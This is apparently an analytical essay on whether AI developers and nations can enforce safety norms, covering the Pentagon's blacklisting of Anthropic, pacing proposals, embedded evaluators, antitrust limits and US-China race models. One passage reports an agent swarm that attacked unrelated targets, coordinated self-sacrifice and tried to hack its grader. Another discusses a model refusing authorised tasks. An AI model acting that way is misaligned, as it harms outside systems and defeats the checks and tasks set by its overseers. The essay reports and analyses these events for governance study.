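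On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

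The two sides disagree about which choice is safer. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The majority worried that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. To a lesser degree, businesses that depend on a model may also see its developer's power to restrict it as a risk.

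Losing the contract alone would not have hurt Anthropic much, because its full value was only about 1.2% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The lost business would be worth at least ten times as much as the contract. Anthropic had a reason to give a high figure while it was suing, and it still grew very fast in 2026. Even so, a rival considering similar limits now has to expect much worse than losing one customer.

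As a buyer, the American military rewarded compliance and penalised Anthropic for a restriction the company considered necessary for safety. The evidence is stronger than for workers, customers or investors because court records document the military's demand, Anthropic's refusal and the penalty. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show that the government would punish a developer for testing more carefully or releasing a model later.

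The penalty may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still buy from a developer with fewer restrictions, but would find it harder to drive away a company's other customers as well.

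## Can developers hold one another to safety norms?

Staff, customers and investors seem to reward a developer only weakly for protecting outsiders, so developers that want a burdensome norm to last may have to enforce it on one another. Theory and the record of other industries suggest three requirements. Developers must be able to see violations, those that punish them must not have to sacrifice much, and the norm must cover newcomers.

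Better detection reduces the penalty needed to enforce a norm. Suppose a developer would gain $163 million, or 1% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, by secretly skipping a precaution. If others have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $326 million to make skipping unprofitable on average. If they have a 10% chance, it must exceed $1.63 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be far too small to deter this, even if the state caught every violator.

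### The break-in at Hugging Face and the July statement

The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 alarmed the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same motives could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

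Rivals could see that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, but not what led to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a late-September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If the report is right, competitors learned of the dismissed warnings about two months after they learned of the hacking, far too late to object.

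Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

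The signatories promised nothing about their own companies, so there was nothing to verify except the names. The statement may still have changed what developers expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each signatory now knows that many others are worried, and that the others know it too. In a Stag Hunt, people need this kind of reassurance before they will risk cooperating. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

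### The September essay and the White House Accord

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models are different, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

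Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own but made the second and third depend on other parties.

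Within hours Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had endorsed the essay. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Over the next few days he added that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026) and that the change would have a cost but be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Outsiders can check whether OpenAI admits evaluators, but checking whether it has slowed down is much harder because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

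On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use |
| A separate internal team | Check that those controls work and that staff fix any problems |
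| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that problems get fixed |

The accord partly meets the first requirement, because an outside auditor may notice violations that rivals can't. It does little for the other two, because it has no legal force and doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, any Chinese developer or companies not yet founded. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success.

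The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could grow into an industry body like the one that inspects American nuclear plants, but that body has the support of an insurer and a government regulator. Without inspections and such support, the meetings could produce standards lax enough to suit the least careful member, as happened with the oil industry's drilling standards.

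### What evaluators had seen by December

Anthropic acted on its promise about evaluators within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team's six members had company equipment and desks.

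Embedded evaluators address a weakness in reports that companies write about themselves. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic argues it can't publish everything, because some facts would help criminals or are commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can see those facts and publish their conclusions.

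METR's first results, on 5 November, show both the value and the limits of this arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Outsiders could hardly have reached that judgement from public documents.

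METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason when developers are racing each other, but a developer could also redact something because it is embarrassing. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers at least know that something is missing.

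In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would require an auditor with such ties to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

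METR was willing to say that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold, which counts somewhat against the first complaint, though the criticism was mild and this is only one case. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings or leave.

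OpenAI introduced its version on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention that promise.

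If Mowshowitz is right, the accord let OpenAI replace a demanding promise with an easier one. A shared standard can improve the worst developers' practices while giving better ones an excuse to do less. Altman made his promise publicly, so anyone could notice the difference, but the only visible penalty so far is criticism. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will treat the agreements as a first stage and expand them.

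### What the companies offered in November

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, proposing federal legislation and describing what Anthropic would do on its own. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable.

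OpenAI replied within hours with two safety principles for the whole industry. 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, adds that OpenAI had published a new framework for managing frontier model safety on 18 November. It also says that Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its essay that OpenAI began assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment in the summer. The two companies may therefore be influencing each other, as one would expect in a race to the top.

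To agree on a pace, developers need a common measure of capability. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI later released figures for its own models, and Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. But even with a shared measure, developers would still have to decide where to set the limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman had taken staff through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree.

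For now, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the delay and the waiting period. METR's team may be able to check both from inside, for example by looking at which models researchers use and when large training runs start, but no rival can do this.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

AI companies already use their models to write code and make chips run more efficiently. At the extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement. He says that AI can't do it yet but may soon be able to, and that no company should let it happen.

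Amodei proposes that the law make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. As 凤凰网 explains, Amodei thinks that even 14 days would prevent the tightest loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. The wait would also give people time to study the new model before it takes part in research.

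*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these measures would achieve. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
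| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the shorter wait assume that developers keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has promised the shorter wait only for itself and only as an experiment.

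In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay has much less effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns once training starts. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company can lose valuable time against its rivals without much changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability.

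A simple calculation shows why waiting periods could do more. This is an original illustration, not the AI Futures Project's model. Suppose AI capability improves at a speed proportional to the capability of the models that do the research, so it grows exponentially at rate g. If those models must be w months old, they are less capable than the newest ones by a factor of e^(−rw), where r is the new growth rate. Therefore:

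r = g e^(−rw)

| Time for capability to double with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.9 months |
| 4 months | 4.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |

The wait slows progress a lot when progress is fast and hardly matters when it is slow. Developers can therefore easily promise to wait today, but they will be most tempted to break that promise later, when keeping it would hold them back more. The calculation also assumes that everyone complies. A developer that ignores the wait while its rivals observe it gains the most when capability is doubling every month.

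The definition of a new model matters too. Amodei's rule would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements, such as ten of 5% each, which compound to 63%.

Lifland would prefer to limit how much computing power developers can use for AI research. Amodei puts more hope in blocking models that reach a capability threshold until their safety and security have improved. Evaluators could check a computing limit by counting chips and hours, whereas capability thresholds have proved hard to measure. But a company could disguise research as work for customers, so someone would still need to look inside the company. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a shared limit on research slowed developers' passage through the most dangerous period by about four years, far more than any of these waiting periods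 would.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the justification. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing AI models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

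Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses work on it and tells the others, which then pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Form of pause | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
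| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | The companies have made no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High | A court could treat it as a plain limit on output |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

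The law therefore discourages the features that an agreement needs in theory. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause more likely to work, but also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. The events of autumn 2026 mostly fit the first row, which is the safest form legally but the weakest in practice, with Anthropic acting alone and inviting others to follow.

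A safety justification might not make an agreement lawful, even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

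There are two main proposals for a safe harbour. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance on pauses would help, but state attorneys general wouldn't have to follow it. Congress could instead require developers to stop when a model passes a set threshold, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Constantin reports that Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

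### Punishment from outside

Congress could impose penalties that developers can't legally or practically impose on one another. Amodei wants a federal law to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports that power but expects disputed judgement calls because no one can yet measure the risks well.

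By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

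A law that let the government block models could restrain even a developer close enough to a decisive lead to ignore fines. It would also cover newcomers, at least American ones, as soon as they built a dangerous model.

Liability raises θ, the share of a precaution's benefit that the developer keeps. If a company must pay for the harm its models do to strangers, it gains by preventing that harm. But no company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, so liability is weakest against the worst dangers. Amodei wants developers to be liable for harm caused by carelessness, but he wants regulation too. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

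Timing may be a bigger problem than design. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and the draft has only one Republican backer. If Amodei was right in September that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, these measures would come too late to prevent it.

### Do the pledges mainly serve the companies that make them?

Many people suspect that leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. 凤凰网 quotes one reader who thinks Anthropic is exploiting public alarm to get a federal charter like a bank's, with its seven founders writing the rules. The same reader thinks OpenAI wants a freeze before its money runs out. Smaller AI labs have a more concrete complaint. In August 2026 the White House discussed regulating frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook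 private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy that the rulebook stayed private.

Fixed costs give some support to this suspicion. If hosting evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at the early 2026 rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. Companies that set the standards can also choose ones they already meet.

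However, some of the proposals burden the leading developers most. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leading company and helps the others catch up. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as California did with its main requirements. They can't exempt every newcomer, because a norm fails if a new company can build a dangerous model without following it. A fair rule would depend on what a model can do, not who built it, and the government would have to pay for some of the testing if small companies could not.

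Others suspect that the pledges are public relations. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another noted that the pause ends around when the new Congress meets.

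Other commenters gave three reasons to think the delay is real. First, Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would be a large sacrifice just to improve its image. Second, faking the delay would gain it little and lose it a lot of trust if discovered. Third, someone inside the company would probably reveal the deception. This last reason depends on employees feeling free to speak, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff across the industry more cautious. METR's team could provide better evidence by checking whether Anthropic starts any large pretraining run before January, if Anthropic lets it publish the answer.

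## Can safety norms survive rivalry between nations?

A federal law could bind every American developer but no Chinese one. No higher authority can punish governments the way governments punish companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond a country's borders. It warns that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

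With only two countries competing, selection between groups can have little effect. The outcome depends on what the two governments decide and what each expects the other to do. A national rule that makes every company take the same precaution protects careful companies from careless rivals at home. But if most of the precaution's benefit goes to the whole world, the rule puts the country's entire industry at a disadvantage to foreign competitors that don't take it. The norm then survives at home only as long as the country can tolerate that disadvantage.

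### A lead as slack

Amodei's September essay applies this reasoning to the United States. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says that American companies' lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. He says that if they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead".

A country with a lead can slow down to work on safety without falling behind. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and Chinese developers keep advancing at the Americans' current speed. The Americans could stop for six months, work at half speed for a year or work at three-quarters speed for two years before the Chinese caught up. But using up the lead leaves less room for caution later. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is public, the level of safety a leader can maintain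 without losing the race is proportional to its lead. A country that has used up half its lead can then maintain only half as much safety, perhaps just as its models become most dangerous.

A leader that stops may keep its lead for longer than the size of that lead suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns or copies from the leader. Gan borrows the assumption that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. For the model to match that assumption, the follower must initially get 81% of its progress from diffusion. At its initial speed it would catch up in less than eight months, but it slows down as the gap shrinks because there is less left to copy.

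tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important number is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese capability is home-grown, and some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

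Slowing down at the wrong time could make the world less safe. Gan models a monthly limit on risk and a delay before developers can use new models for research, similar to the waiting period that Amodei proposes. Both rules reduce the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe, but in Gan's scenario they raise the global chance, because most of the delay comes late, when models are already very capable and the follower can catch up. The scenario assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, which makes its progress more dangerous. This is a reason to check when a rule would slow developers down, but it isn't strong evidence against waiting periods.

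### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones differ widely. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in performance in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, so it has a reason to prefer a low figure.

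Estimates in months suggest a more comfortable American lead. According to Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*), a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the American frontier. Ahmed (2026; *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

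A gap between two models can be small in test scores but large in months. If one model scores 95% on a test and another scores 92%, the remaining questions may be the hardest and take many months to master. The gap in months is more useful for judging slack, although any comparison of released models leaves out those that companies use only internally.

The American advantage in computing power may matter more than the advantage in models. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American developers rely on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese developers try to manage with less. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but would take 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

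A lead of four to nine months easily covers Anthropic's six-week delay, and probably a 90-day waiting period. It is far too short for the slowdown that developers would choose together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where a common rule adds 51 months to the most dangerous period.

### What rivals know about each other

The American government has to decide how much slack to spend without knowing exactly how much it has. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how such knowledge affects risk. They adapt the model of Armstrong and colleagues to two states and add luck. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, and state 1 wins with probability:

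1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. Suppose one state gains an edge of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of the maximum level of safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 2, to 65% if m is 6 and to 88% if m is 20. Cutting safety is more tempting in a more decisive race, so risk generally rises with m.

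When states learn a rival's capability, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut back on safety to get ahead if it is narrow. In the paper's main example, which assumes strong enmity, open knowledge is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that, where a small edge can decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness therefore applies mainly to such races.

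The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans hurried to build their own. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But accurate information about a close rival sped up the space race. The public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 led President Eisenhower to prioritize an American satellite project he had allowed to lag. These cases illustrate the model but barely test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one example for each combination of secrecy and gap size.

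The risk also depends on whose carelessness can cause a disaster. In the basic model only the winner's safety matters, but either country's AI could cause a catastrophe before the race is won. If either can, each state takes less care, because its own precautions do less to protect it. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, the paper's formula implies that each chooses 55% as much safety as in the basic model.

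### When safer technology leads to more risk

Progress in safety research reduces the competitive disadvantage of caution, but it also makes recklessness less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

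In an example with fairly low enmity, the states always use the most powerful version if its risk is below about 17% per attempt. If the risk is above about 20%, they can settle into never using it. A safety improvement that reduces the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore do harm. Suppose each state makes one attempt. If both use a safer version with a 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. If the improvement leads both to switch to the powerful version, the chance rises to about 29%.

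Through this effect, called risk compensation, a technique that makes an AI system only somewhat more reliable could lead a government to deploy it in a role where it otherwise would not have been used. This is not an argument against safety research in general, because once states are using the most powerful version anyway, making it safer reduces the danger.

In the model, holding a rival back can also increase the danger. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. China's AI industry is capable and only months behind, so the second case is a serious possibility. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*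 draws a similar conclusion about individual players, although its evidence on falling behind was weak.

### Could both countries want to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether each country would keep racing regardless of what the other did depends on C, the damage from losing control of superintelligent AI divided by the value of winning safely. In their model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses runs none.

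A simplified calculation with invented odds shows how a state's best choice between racing and pausing changes. Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize that only one can have. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 90% of the time, and a catastrophe hits both states.

| Damage from losing control (C) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races | Result |
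|---|---|---|---|
| Less than about 2 times the prize | Race | Race | Both race |
| About 2 to 22 times | Pause | Race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| More than about 22 times | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

The middle row is a Stag Hunt, and it covers a wide range of beliefs about the danger. A government in this position would join a pause it expected its rival to keep, but would not pause alone. Roussel and colleagues also find a case in which only the leader pauses, because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway. The laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. Governments are most tempted to race when they are almost level.

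Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more likely to see the danger as great enough to justify a pause. They cite warnings from scientists and a finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. Their evidence comes mostly from researchers and the public, whereas the model is about what the leaders of both states believe.

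### What happened to two arms agreements

Rival nations have sometimes agreed to give up dangerous technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons left it with little need for biological ones.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many worked in institutes that officially did civilian research. Others worked in closed cities, which Emery-Xu and colleagues note were missing from most maps. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the cause only in 1992.

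Without inspections, honest countries could not prove they were complying. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the programme who left for the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Countries later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

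Nuclear agreements did better because each side could check that the other was complying. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles and used satellites to watch each other's silos. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, inspectors also visited bases and factories, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

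Verification did not make these agreements permanent. Inspections under the 1987 treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

Countries also had less to gain from cheating on nuclear missiles than on biological weapons. When each side had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance. The Soviet biological programme could give the Soviet Union a whole class of weapons that the United States had given up. A ban without inspections mainly restrains countries that don't much want the weapon.

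| | Biological weapons | Nuclear missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | Little, since vaccine and weapons work can look alike | Silos, missiles and warheads | Chips and data centres, but not new algorithms or careful habits |
| Military gain from secret cheating | Large in the eyes of Soviet leaders | Small, given the size of both arsenals | Possibly decisive |
| Time to respond | Long, because either side could also rely on nuclear weapons | Years | Perhaps months |

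Inspectors could count much of the equipment used for frontier AI, as they can with nuclear missiles, but a country that cheated successfully might gain an enormous advantage, as with biological weapons. An agreement that limits computing power would be easier to check than one that requires developers to test their models honestly.

Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security. For example, an inspector who knows a data centre well enough to rule out secret training might also learn how to sabotage it.

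### Why a pause would get harder to keep

Gan examines whether the United States and China could maintain a verified pause like the one in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the two countries stop developing more capable AI in 2035 and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and developers may train models only in data centres that inspectors have audited.

In Gan's model, a pause can last as long as each country gains more from the pause than it must spend on monitoring the other. The amount of monitoring needed depends on how quickly a country that cheats could get ahead. Because computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, a secret project could advance faster each year. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier, but two years later it would need only 5.7. Once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months,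 adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Conditions | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring at double the cost | It cannot begin |

These periods are all much shorter than Plan A's five years. The exact figures depend on assumed values for what each country wants, so they matter less than the mechanism. Growth in computing power causes the process, so limits on new chips should slow it. Cheaper ways of detecting secret training would also help, so research on verification before any agreement could make a longer pause possible.

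### Where China and the United States stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, economic officials from both countries discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House then announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments, which planned the next exchange for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

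The channel works much like the nuclear hotlines of the Cold War. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. But a hotline can't reveal secret training or stop either country from racing. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argues that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

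Both governments have sent mixed signals. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Yet the Trump administration brokered the White House Accord four days after the summit, and China's government reacted angrily to an American plan for slowing down.

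Amodei proposed that plan in an essay that also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The ministry was responding to one executive's essay, not to American policy, but its reaction suggests how Beijing might receive a similar official proposal.

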